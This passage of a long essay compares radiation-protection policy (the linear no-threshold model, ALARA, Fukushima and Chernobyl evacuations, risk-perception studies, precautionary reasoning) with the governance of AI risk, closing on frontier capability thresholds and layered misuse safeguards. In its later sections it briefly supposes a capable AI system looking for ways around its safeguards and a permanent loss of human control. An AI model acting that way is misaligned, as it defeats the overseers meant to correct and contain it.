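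Anyone who publishes an acceptable level of risk, for AI or anything else, should expect critics to multiply it. If twenty developers each ran a one-in-a-million chance per year of an AI disaster that kills a thousand people, the chance of at least one such disaster in ten years would be about 1 in 5,000. Critics would be right to do this calculation, and a developer could prepare for it by stating how much risk it thinks the whole industry should be allowed to impose. Keeping the number private would avoid the argument without making anyone safer. The NRC still grants exemptions without a general cut-off, so people have to infer from individual decisions how much risk it accepts. A published number probably has a better chance of being accepted if the people at risk have some say in setting it, and if meeting it does not end the duty to reduce the risk further.

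## What a no-safe-dose message does to public fear

Critics of LNT often argue that when officials say every dose carries some risk, people may come to fear doses that almost certainly won't hurt them, and that this fear may do more damage than the radiation. *Myths and Facts in Radiation Risks*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, describes overly conservative standards, including LNT, as part of a climate of "radiophobia". The argument combines two claims, that people fear radiation more than its measured harm warrants and that LNT and ALARA are the reason, but the evidence for the first is much better.

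### Dread and the unknown

In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein began measuring how people judge risks, an approach now known as psychometric research. For *Rating the Risks*, they asked four groups of Americans to compare the risks of 30 activities and technologies. The groups were members of the League of Women Voters, college students, members of a business club, and professional risk experts. Each person gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk and the business club ranked it eighth, while the experts thought it much less risky. The experts rated X-rays as riskier than any other group did.

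The experts' scores closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. The other groups' scores followed deaths only loosely. These groups believed nuclear power killed few people in an ordinary year, but they were thinking about disasters. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and over 25% expected at least 100,000. The main official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people, with odds of about two million to one against it in the next year. That figure covered only deaths soon after the accident. The study also estimated that later cancers would kill tens of thousands, so an answer of 10,000 was not absurd.

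The researchers also had people rate each item on nine other qualities, such as whether the risk is voluntary and whether science understands it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, and the researchers used factor analysis to reduce them to two factors. Slovic's later review, *Perception of risk* (1987), calls them "dread risk" and "unknown risk". A hazard scores high on dread if people feel they can't control it, it could kill many of them at once, and some people bear the danger while others benefit. It scores high on the unknown factor if it is new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality.

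Slovic used the two factors to explain why an accident that kills few people can have enormous consequences. A train crash reveals little new about the risks of trains, but an accident in an unfamiliar system may signal that something much worse could happen, and people respond to that signal more than to the number of victims. His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the time but led to stricter rules and much more opposition to nuclear power. This reaction can be reasonable. The official safety study had put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, so a partial meltdown after only a few hundred reactor-years of American experience gave people good reason to wonder whether the estimate was too low.

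### Harm from fear and from protection

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 forced more than 150,000 people from their homes. According to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*, more than 50 hospital patients died during or soon after the evacuation, from causes such as hypothermia and kidney failure, because moving them interrupted their care. Nearly 1,500 evacuees over 65 died within about a year from the stress of their changed living conditions. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) covered 715 people admitted to five nursing homes in Minamisoma, a city near the plant. Their death rate after the disaster was about 2.7 times the rate before it. The increase varied widely between homes, so how staff moved residents and cared for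 them afterwards probably made a large difference.

The official totals need careful reading because, as *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* explains, "disaster-related death" is a legal term in Japan. A bereaved family has to apply, and a local committee decides, without uniform standards and sometimes without a medical evaluation. Fukushima Prefecture has recognised more than 2,300 such deaths. *A Comparison of the Contents of Disaster Nursing Practices and Perceived Difficulties* puts the combined total for neighbouring Iwate and Miyagi at about 1,400, even though the tsunami killed far more people there. The long nuclear evacuation is the obvious explanation for most of the difference.

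When the government told everyone within 20 kilometres to leave, the reactors were out of control and nobody knew how much radiation would escape, so it would be unfair to blame all these deaths on fear or on LNT. But LNT does not support an evacuation regardless of how many people it kills. At 5% per sievert, preventing 1,500 cancer deaths requires avoiding 30,000 person-sieverts, or 200 millisieverts for each of 150,000 evacuees. The United Nations committee on radiation estimated that leaving the 20-kilometre zone spared adults at most about 50 millisieverts in the first year. The case for evacuating frail people in their eighties was weaker still, since few would have lived long enough to develop a cancer from the radiation. An official who did the LNT arithmetic could have concluded that many patients should stay indoors until somebody could move them safely.

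*Effect of Radiological Countermeasures on Subjective Well-Being and Radiation Anxiety* (Murakami, Takebayashi and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate of the "happy life expectancy" that evacuees lost, meaning years of life in which they felt happy. By that estimate, psychological distress took away roughly ten to a hundred times as many of these years as radiation-induced cancer did. Some of that distress came from fear of radiation, but evacuees had also lost their homes, jobs and neighbours.

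The same difficulty arises with Chernobyl. In 2006 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, described mental health as the largest public health problem the accident had caused. In the studies it reviewed, people from affected areas had anxiety levels about twice as high as those of comparison groups and were three to four times as likely to report several unexplained physical symptoms. Many of the people from affected areas had also been forced to move and had lived through the collapse of the Soviet Union.

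The effects of fear are easier to isolate in Greece, because nobody had to move. Chernobyl's fallout gave the average Greek less than 1 millisievert in the first year. In 1987 Dimitrios Trichopoulos and colleagues reported in the *British Medical Journal* that births had fallen sharply about nine months after the accident. They estimated that 23% of early pregnancies, including about 2,500 that were otherwise wanted, had ended in abortion because of fear of radiation. The number is uncertain because they inferred it from the drop in births rather than counting abortions directly. Some obstetricians had at first thought it prudent to advise termination.

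Under the LNT formula, 1 millisievert adds about a 1 in 20,000 chance of fatal cancer. A foetus may be more sensitive than an adult, but even several times that risk would be tiny, and malformations become a concern only at doses around a hundred times higher. The Greek doctors and parents acted as though any dose were dangerous, not as though risk were proportional to dose. Sweden received more fallout and also based its radiation protection on LNT, yet researchers there found no sign that fear of radiation had increased abortions. Although LNT may have made the Greek reaction possible, it was not enough to cause it.

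### Do precautions reassure people or alarm them?

A doctor may tell a patient that an X-ray is harmless and then cover the patient with a lead blanket. *Addressing Risk Perceptions of Low-Dose Radiation Exposure* (Hurlbert, Shasko and Neetz, 2022) reports that a participant at a Canadian policy conference called this inconsistent. A precaution might reassure people that somebody is dealing with a problem, but it might also alarm them by suggesting that the problem exists.

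Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested both possibilities, using the radio waves from mobile phones and their masts. These waves, unlike X-rays, do not ionise atoms, and nobody has established that they harm health at levels below the legal limits. In the first experiment, 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck read a short text and rated from 1 to 7 how threatened they felt by "electrosmog". The basic text told them that people were debating the risks and that an international commission considered the present limits adequate. Three of the four versions added a precaution:

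- The commission recommended keeping exposure as low as possible.
- Many local communities wanted masts kept away from places such as schools and hospitals.
- Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend long periods.

People who read about a precaution felt more threatened, and which precaution they read about made little difference. The effect was modest: the version people read explained about 5% of the variation in their answers. The recommendation closest to ALARA, to keep exposure as low as possible, was the only one whose effect fell just short of statistical significance. Half the participants also read that some scientists doubted whether current protection was sufficient, and this had no detectable effect. If anything, people took the precaution as stronger evidence of danger than the scientific doubt meant to justify it.

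The second experiment, with 84 people, tested a different precaution, a demand by local authorities that residents have a say in where masts go. The demand did not significantly change how threatened people felt, but it lowered their trust in public health protection by about half a standard deviation. That estimate is very imprecise because the sample was so small, and most participants were young.

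Later studies found smaller effects. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) reported a larger experiment in nine countries, which gave only partial support to the claim that precautions raise perceived risk and none to the hope that they lower it. *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2019) pooled the available experiments. On average, reading about precautions raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26) and that of masts by 0.17. For phones, this means that a randomly chosen person who had read about a precaution would give a higher risk rating than one who had not about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

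People who rate a risk higher are not necessarily afraid. *The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (Böhmert, 2018) reports that precautionary advice did not make people more anxious or produce more symptoms in those who wrongly thought a Wi-Fi antenna was exposing them. The advice may still affect behaviour. In an earlier study that Böhmert describes, 54% of people who read a booklet with precautions were inclined to change how they used their phones, compared with 35% of people whose booklet omitted the precautions.

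The largest recent test found even less alarm. Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, randomly assigned 2,169 people in Germany and Greece to read basic information, the same information with simple advice on reducing exposure, or a longer version that also explained the idea of precaution. The simple advice did not significantly increase worry or reduce trust. It did make people judge phones more dangerous "if you do not take any precautions", by 0.27 standard deviations, but advice to take precautions more or less implies that danger. It also made them more confident that they could protect themselves. The longer explanation, which the researchers had hoped would calm people, left them slightly more worried than the basic text did.

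The difference between the two countries was much larger than any effect of the messages. Greek participants averaged 4.3 on the seven-point worry scale and Germans 2.55. Greece has stricter limits on exposure than international bodies recommend. Those limits might have caused the worry or been a response to it, and we can't tell which by comparing only two countries.

Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues suggest that advice people can follow themselves may worry them less than precautions an institution takes for them, although their study didn't test the second kind. If they are right, the older results are the better guide to ALARA, because people who live near a nuclear plant can't reduce its emissions themselves. All of this evidence is indirect, because none of the experiments used ionising radiation or told people that harm continues down to zero dose. The experiments make it plausible that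 such a message raises perceived risk a little, but they can't explain thousands of abortions.

Evidence from Fukushima does involve ionising radiation, but it is harder to interpret because nobody assigned people to groups at random. Murakami and colleagues surveyed 1,023 residents in 2016 and matched people who had taken part in each protective measure with similar people who had not. Families who had taken part in thyroid screening reported a larger fall in anxiety about radiation, but people who used the results also reported more stress. The screening found small cysts or nodules in almost half of the children, which worried parents even though they were medically harmless and about as common in other prefectures. People who attended public meetings about radiation, or used what others had learned there, reported a rise in anxiety, perhaps because worried people are more likely to attend.

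Takamura (2026), in *Evolving Public Awareness of Radiation in Post-Disaster Japan*, surveyed 5,257 adults across Japan in 2024. After more than a decade of monitoring, screening and official caution, Fukushima's residents knew more about radiation and rated its health risks lower than people elsewhere did, a reversal of earlier findings. The most frightened people may have moved away, but the result still counts against the view that precautions steadily increase fear.

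### Where else the fear could come from

Under LNT, a millisievert carries the same risk whether it comes from a nuclear plant, a medical scan or radon, the natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses. But *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that in surveys in the United States and elsewhere, people consistently rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks and X-rays and radon as much lower ones. Most radiation experts are less worried than the public about nuclear power and more worried about X-rays and radon. Medical imaging and radon supplied about 85% of Americans' radiation dose, according to 2009 figures that Hurlbert and colleagues cite, and nuclear plants supplied almost none. LNT can't explain why people fear some sources so much more than others. Slovic points to trust in the people who run a technology and to its personal benefits, both of which favour doctors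 over nuclear companies.

LNT could still raise fear of every source a little. Hurlbert and colleagues, critics of the model, surveyed 2,112 people in Ontario and Saskatchewan, and more than 70% thought that even a few microsieverts might harm their health. Under LNT this belief is correct, since 5 microsieverts adds about a 1 in 4 million chance of fatal cancer, though Hurlbert and colleagues present it as confusion. *Perception of low dose radiation risks among radiation researchers in Korea* reports a similar survey, in which about 23% of the researchers also considered such doses harmful. People sometimes accept a dose they think might harm them. Only 15% of the Canadians had ever declined an X-ray, although a majority considered chest X-rays at least slightly dangerous.

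In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), the historian Spencer Weart traces public fear of nuclear energy to images that were circulating soon after the discovery of radioactivity, such as death rays, mutants, mad scientists and the end of the world. H. G. Wells described cities destroyed by "atomic bombs" in a novel of 1914. Hiroshima made such destruction real, and Weart argues that people later transferred much of their fear of the bomb to reactors. *Should the current radiation protection paradigm and its recommendations be modified* also traces the fear back more than a century, to injuries among early users of X-rays and radioactive sources. A scientific panel first recommended a linear model in the United States in 1956, decades after these fears began.

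Secrecy and false reassurance gave people further reasons to worry. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test spread fallout over inhabited Pacific islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that the islanders had no burns and were well, but many soon developed burns, and one of the fishermen died that September. In 1986 the Soviet government waited almost three days before telling the public about Chernobyl. In 2011 Japanese officials held back forecasts of where Fukushima's radioactive plume would go, and some evacuees fled into its path.

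LNT did play some part in public fear of radiation. In the late 1950s, the chemist Linus Pauling and other opponents of weapons tests used linear estimates to project large numbers of deaths and birth defects worldwide from tiny doses. More recently, critics quoted in Physics Today's *Experts publish dueling messages on low radiation doses* have blamed research papers that assume LNT for alarming news coverage of medical scans. But the model became official policy in the same years as the fallout scare, so their effects on public opinion are very hard to separate. I think LNT has probably amplified a fear that would have existed without it.

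Abandoning LNT would not reliably calm people. The NRC's 1990 declaration that some doses were too small to regulate was meant to be reassuring, but it provoked strong opposition.

### The trouble with "radiophobia"

John Lindberg traces the word "radiophobia" to 1903, when it referred to radio waves, and says it came to refer to ionising radiation in the late 1950s. He accepts that the word is a misnomer, because people's reactions to radiation do not fit the diagnostic criteria for a phobia, but he still uses it for the mismatch between radiation's actual health effects and the effects people perceive.

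After Chernobyl, Soviet officials dismissed residents' complaints of illness as "radiophobia," although some of the residents' fears were justified. Children who drank milk contaminated with radioactive iodine had a much higher risk of thyroid cancer, so parents who distrusted official assurances and threw out the milk were protecting their children. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people exposed when they were young.

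Even when people overestimate the number of likely deaths, calling their attitude a phobia treats all of it as a mistake. Slovic's dread factor partly measures who bears a risk and who benefits, and a better estimate of the cancer risk doesn't change that. Slovic writes that differences in knowledge do not explain the gap between experts and the public in any simple way. "Radiophobia" fairly describes the advice some Greek doctors gave in 1986, but applying the word to everyone who opposes a nuclear plant assumes, without showing it, that their opposition is irrational.

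### Public fear of AI

Advanced AI seems likely to score high on both of Slovic's factors. It is new, experts disagree about it, some of its possible harms are catastrophic, and most people have no say in how companies develop it. If so, even a minor AI accident could have a large effect as a signal of further danger.

Research on public attitudes to AI only partly tests this. The survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether AI is an opportunity or a risk and how predictable its consequences are. The question about predictability comes close to measuring Slovic's unknown factor. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, finds that people worry mainly about jobs, privacy and loss of control. In one global survey, 53% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. Loss of control belongs to the dread factor, but unemployment and surveillance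 are different from the sudden mass deaths that people associated with nuclear power. Many of the surveys in the review also predate today's much more capable models.

Averages may also hide important differences. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) argues that most research relates one variable to another across a whole population and so misses groups with different combinations of worries. A country where everyone is mildly concerned could have the same average as one where half the people are terrified and half are indifferent, but the two would probably react very differently to an accident.

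There is even less evidence on how the public reacts when a developer warns about its own models. The mobile-phone experiments suggest that announcing safeguards is unlikely to calm people and may worry them slightly. A company's warning that its model could help someone build a weapon also gives ordinary people nothing to do, which may make it more like the announcement of a stricter limit on phone masts than advice to use a headset. But the messages in those experiments mostly came from public authorities. A company that warns about its own product might gain trust by admitting something against its interest, or lose it if people take the warning as a boast about the product's power. An experiment could test this by showing people the same warning from a developer, a regulator and an independent scientist, and measuring trust separately from perceived risk.

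## Small widespread harms and rare catastrophes as grounds for caution

People who fear nuclear power are mostly thinking of disasters, whereas the linear no-threshold (LNT) model matters most for small doses spread over many people. A diffuse harm slightly raises the risk to each of many people, while most of the expected harm from a tail risk comes from rare, very large events. Either can justify a cautious default, but for different reasons, and the consequences of a wrong estimate also differ.

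### Fifty deaths and 800,000 deaths

Suppose a million people each receive 1 millisievert, the usual yearly limit for the public. At 5% per sievert, LNT gives

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001\text{ Sv} \times 0.05\text{ per Sv} = 50\text{ deaths}$$

If such small doses do no harm, the true number is zero. Harrison, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Low doses of ionising radiation*, find strong support for using the linear no-threshold (LNT) model in radiation protection, but think direct evidence of effects at around 10 millisieverts or below will probably never appear.

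Official bodies warn against using sums like this one to predict harm. The United Nations committee on radiation, UNSCEAR (2012), does not recommend estimating health effects by multiplying very low doses by large populations when the doses are no higher than natural background levels. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* advises against calculating cancer deaths from trivial individual doses, but still recommends collective dose for comparing protective measures. The figure of 50 deaths is therefore reasonable for deciding how much protection to buy, but nobody knows whether 50 people would die.

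Suppose a technology has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. The expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year, but in any given year the technology would kill either no one or everyone. Over a century, the chance that it kills everyone is about 1%.

Both estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The spending figures below use the NRC's $5,200 per person-rem.

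| True risk | Deaths from 1 millisievert to a million people | Worth spending to prevent them | Expected deaths a year from the catastrophe | Chance of the catastrophe within a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times lower than estimated | 0.5 | $5.2 million | 8,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| As estimated | 50 | $520 million | 800,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 times higher than estimated | 5,000 | $52 billion | 80 million | 63% |

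A $100 million filter that prevented the whole radiation dose would be well worth buying if the estimate is right, but not if it is a hundred times too high. A safeguard that halved the risk of catastrophe for $10 billion a year would be worth buying in both cases. Even at the lowest risk in the table, it would prevent 4,000 expected deaths a year, worth $36 billion at the NRC's $9 million per life (a generous figure for the whole world). But this holds only for fairly cheap safeguards. One that cost $1 trillion a year would be worth buying at a risk of 1 in 10,000, but at 1 in a million it would cost far more than its benefits were worth.

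The two cases differ more when the estimate of harm is too low. For radiation, evidence limits how far LNT can understate the harm. Harrison and colleagues put natural radiation in the UK at about 2.3 millisieverts a year, or 0.16 sievert over 70 years. If the slope were a hundred times steeper than LNT's, natural radiation alone would give about 80% of people a fatal cancer. Even if natural radiation caused every fatal cancer, a straight line could be only about 25 times steeper, and the million people would suffer about 1,250 deaths instead of 50. No comparable check exists for a new technology that might kill everyone, because past centuries of survival are not evidence of its safety and nobody would be left to correct the estimate after a catastrophe. If the true risk were 1% a year, the catastrophe would more likely than not happen within 70 years.

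A 1-in-160-million chance of killing everybody also comes to 50 expected deaths, though, so someone who cares only about expected deaths should treat it exactly like the millisievert. Any case for extra caution about catastrophes has to rest on something other than their size.

### Arguments for extra caution

Many of these arguments are made under the name of the precautionary principle, which has no agreed wording. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 holds only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 is stronger because it calls for precautions and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

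The economic argument concerns irreversible acts. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. They showed that waiting has extra value if people may learn more in the meantime, even for a risk-neutral decision-maker. Economists call this quasi-option value.

Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being safe, and releasing it yields a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 80 if it is not. The expected value of releasing it now is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 80 = 1$. Waiting a year reduces the benefit to 8, but if people learn by then whether the technology is safe, they will release it only if it is, and the expected value rises to $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$. If they learn nothing, releasing it after a year is worth $7.2 - 8 = -0.8$, which is worse than releasing it now. If people could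 withdraw a dangerous technology early, limiting the loss to 5 instead of 80, releasing it now would be worth 8.5 and would be better than waiting.

The argument therefore depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a real chance to learn. The OECD adds that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, for example when a company buys equipment that has only one use. Anyone who proposes a pause on these grounds should be able to say what people will learn during it.

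A more demanding argument uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule it is hopeless. In the encyclopedia's example, one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the 15 is 99% likely. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on criteria suggested by John Rawls, argued in 2006 that the rule makes sense only under four conditions:

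- Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic possibilities.

A millisievert of exposure meets maximin's conditions about insecure probabilities and realistic harm, but it fails the other two, because people care about the electricity or the X-ray that comes with the dose and routinely accept larger risks of death. Maximin therefore doesn't support LNT, which has to be justified by the evidence and by the relative harms of over- and under-regulation.

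Human extinction is unacceptable, so for that risk the argument depends mostly on whether people care little about the gains they would give up. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon's argument about climate catastrophe, which the encyclopedia also describes, compares "Unnecessary Expenditure" with "Methane Nightmare". The choice is easy if the worst result of caution is wasted money. It is harder when caution could delay a technology that might cure diseases, because a patient dying of one may care about that gain more than anything else.

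*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. Ambiguity aversion means deciding pessimistically because nobody can put a sharp probability on the outcomes. Risk avoidance means giving worse outcomes extra weight. Risk avoidance can explain why rare catastrophes differ from small widespread harms, since it matters most when one possible outcome is far worse than all the others. Ambiguity aversion can't explain the difference, because nobody can put a sharp probability on LNT being correct either.

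Cautious rules can also contradict each other. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake is dying and adding iron might save it, make no difference, or fail. Losing the lake counts as a loss of 12, and the iron does 5 of damage. Maximin rules out the iron, because adding it raises the worst possible loss from 12 to 17. Minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible gap between the result and the best one available in hindsight, favours the iron, because adding it reduces that gap from 7 to 5. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and disputes that any single rule, including Gardiner's, could describe what careful people do.

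The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a looser rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), arguing for precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. He gives three grounds: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now but bring benefits much later, and some dangers have no known probabilities. The first two are empirical claims that hold for some hazards but not others. Americans in the 1970s, for instance, gave nuclear accidents plenty of weight, so a regulator had little reason to correct for neglect.

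### Fat tails

The share of expected deaths that comes from the largest events depends on how quickly events become rarer as they become deadlier. If events ten times as deadly are a hundred times rarer, the largest ones add little to expected deaths. If they are only ten times rarer, events that kill thousands, millions and billions contribute equally. If they are five times rarer, each tenfold increase in deaths doubles the contribution, and an analyst who ignores everything larger than past disasters will miss most of the risk.

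Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gave a reason to expect fat tails wherever people must learn about a danger from limited data. Suppose future losses follow a bell curve. If we knew its spread, extreme losses would be so improbable that we could ignore them. But we have to estimate the spread from a finite number of observations, and the true spread may be wider than our estimate. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a curve that looks almost the same in the middle but has a tail that shrinks much more slowly.

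Weitzman combined this with ordinary risk aversion, which makes an extra unit of consumption more valuable the poorer people are. As disasters get more severe, their probability falls more slowly than the value of an extra unit rises. The expected value of one more unit of future consumption is then infinite, unless the analyst sets a limit on how severe a disaster can be. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

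One objection is that infinities have no place in a sensible decision. Weitzman replied that a floor on consumption easily removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on the floor, which nobody knows how to set. Using a typical value for a human life, he put the floor at about 1% of present consumption. If civilisation is worth ten times as much per person, the floor drops to 0.1%. A credible analysis would have to include consumption losses of 99% or more, which no climate model did at the time.

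Weitzman's dismal theorem applies only when losses have no known upper limit. He accepted that fat tails matter much less when a danger threatens only a small part of what people have. This is true of the million people exposed to a millisievert each, because the evidence on natural radiation limits how large their losses could be. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution is important but found that the theorem's conditions do not hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. Those ideas are a good reason to distrust an analysis that leaves out the tail, but they can't be used to work out how much to spend.

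### Objections and replies

Precaution can itself lead to disaster. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) called the strong form of the principle "literally paralyzing", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. For example, a country that refuses nuclear reactors for fear of accidents may burn more coal and add to the climate risk that worried Weitzman.

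Defenders reply that only severe dangers should trigger the principle, and that the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. That answers the charge of paralysis, but someone still has to compare the risks. Suppose advanced AI would save 5 million lives a year through better medicine. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 1,600. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much smaller reduction.

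Critics also call weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as Rio's, empty, since hardly anyone demands absolute proof before acting. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher Daniel Steel's answer that even a weak version rules out some ways of making decisions. The history of LNT suggests he is right. A regulator who waited for proof that a millisievert causes cancer would never act, and Rio forbids making decisions that way.

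A different objection is that tiny probabilities could control every decision. With 8 billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to 8 expected deaths, and anyone can invent such a chance. They can just as easily invent a chance that the precaution itself will cause the catastrophe. According to Hopster, all scholars of the principle seem to agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility rather than a far-fetched one. David Resnik, another philosopher whose view the encyclopedia describes, would ask for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as a precedent or a close analogy.

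This filter is necessary, but its threshold is hard to set, and it has the same weakness as the NRC's abandoned exemption policy. If regulators ignore every one-in-a-million risk, they could ignore a thousand that together add up to a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Nor is 1 in 10,000 a year a tiny probability by the standards of safety engineering. The official study of the 1970s put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and regulators did not treat it as too small to plan for. Critics can fairly dispute whether anyone has good grounds for such a number for AI.

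Delay may also increase the danger if others carry on, as AI companies often argue. Suppose a careful developer's model would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's 3%. If the careful developer stops and the rival takes its place, the risk triples. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, a developer that waits alone does not keep the option open, because someone else can take the irreversible step. This is a strong objection to some unilateral pauses but a much weaker one to rules that bind everyone. It also depends on a factual claim about what the rival would do, which a developer with a product to sell has an interest in believing.

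### How nuclear power treats the two kinds of risk

A working reactor causes small routine doses and might also have a serious accident, and regulators handle these differently. For routine doses they use LNT, dose limits and ALARA. The ICRP applies dose limits only to doses that people are certain to receive from planned activities. It calls doses from possible accidents "potential exposures" and tells designers to assess the probability of an accident and add engineering safeguards to match. The two approaches overlap, because the ICRP's version of ALARA also covers the likelihood of exposure, and analysts still need a dose-response model to estimate cancers after an accident. But for accident risk, whether the dose-response slope should be halved matters much less than how often reactors melt down.

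To estimate that, analysts list the events that could start an accident and multiply the frequency of each by the chances that the safeguards fail. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts and the containment building fails once in 10, the chance of a large release is one in a million per year.

Multiplying cautious inputs tends to exaggerate a risk, but multiplying failure rates can badly understate one, because the failures may share a cause. For example, multiplying the failure rates of a pipe and its two safeguards might give a 1-in-a-million chance of an accident per year. If an earthquake with a 1-in-50,000 chance per year would break the pipe and disable both safeguards, the true risk is 21 times that estimate. At Fukushima, one tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors. Regulators set numerical goals for accident risk, but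 they also require several layers of protection and expect plants to report and study minor failures. These are far more common than meltdowns and can expose a cause that the analysts missed.

### Diffuse and catastrophic harms from AI

AI also causes harms of both kinds. Suppose a billion people each ask a chatbot one medical question a year, and one answer in 10 million leads to a death. That would be 100 deaths a year, spread so thinly that the victims' families might never suspect the cause. ALARA is a decent model for this kind of harm, since the developer can keep reducing the error rate as long as the improvement is worth its cost. The developer is also better placed than a radiation regulator, because it can sample the answers, have doctors check them and correct the model, whereas nobody can tell from a tumour whether a millisievert of radiation caused it.

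For an AI-assisted pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI, the uncertainty is about whether a chain of events could happen at all, how likely each step is and whether the safeguards would fail together. Reactor accident analysis deals with the same questions, so it is the closer precedent for catastrophic AI risk. LNT and ALARA are precedents mainly for AI's everyday harms, because a catastrophe doesn't come from adding up small exposures and so has no dose-response slope to dispute. Proof that a millisievert is harmless would strengthen the case against strict limits on routine doses, but it would not show whether AI developers are too cautious about catastrophes.

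Accident analysis will still be harder for AI than for reactors. Engineers have failure records for pumps and valves, whereas a capable AI system, or a person misusing it, might look for ways around safeguards. The amount of radioactive material in a reactor also limits the damage it can do. Nobody has established a limit for advanced AI, and Weitzman's argument is strongest when the limit is unknown. An AI developer therefore has less reason than a reactor operator to trust a small calculated probability, and more reason to pay for safeguards that would still work if the calculation were wrong.

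## Conservative capability thresholds for frontier AI

A developer that cannot trust its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe can still set thresholds for a model's capabilities, which are easier to measure. The leading AI companies have mostly taken this approach in their frontier safety frameworks, and the thresholds apply even if nobody knows how likely a model is to cause harm.

### How an if-then rule works

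The developer starts by naming a dangerous ability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a typical one is the ability to help people with a basic technical background create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then tests its models for that ability. In one kind of test, novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates. The developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if the model reaches the threshold.

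Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-3 safeguards aim to stop people with fairly modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and to prevent theft of the model. Plans from October 2024, kept in Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), included four layers of protection against misuse. Anthropic would vet users who needed looser restrictions, screen requests and answers in real time with smaller AI models called classifiers, analyse suspicious traffic more slowly afterwards, and respond quickly when somebody found a way around the safeguards.

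Tests of this kind can easily understate an ability. A model may do much better if testers let it reason step by step or count the best of several attempts, and Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out these basic techniques. Its original policy also called for a safety buffer, meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale, so that a test would give warning well before a model crossed the threshold. Anthropic later conceded that it had not designed its tests in one area to provide this buffer, and that its methods could not confidently predict one.

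### Treating the threshold as crossed

Suppose a test gives a model a score of $m$, which could be wrong by up to $e$ in either direction, and the threshold is $T$. There are three possible results:

- If $m + e < T$, the developer can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.
- If $m - e > T$, the model has clearly crossed it.
- Anywhere in between, the test cannot settle the question.

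The cautious default is to add the safeguards as soon as the developer can no longer rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. Real assessments rarely produce a single score with a clear margin of error, but the default also applies when experts have to weigh many imperfect tests. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the model without the safeguards, much as LNT puts it on anyone who claims that a small dose is harmless.

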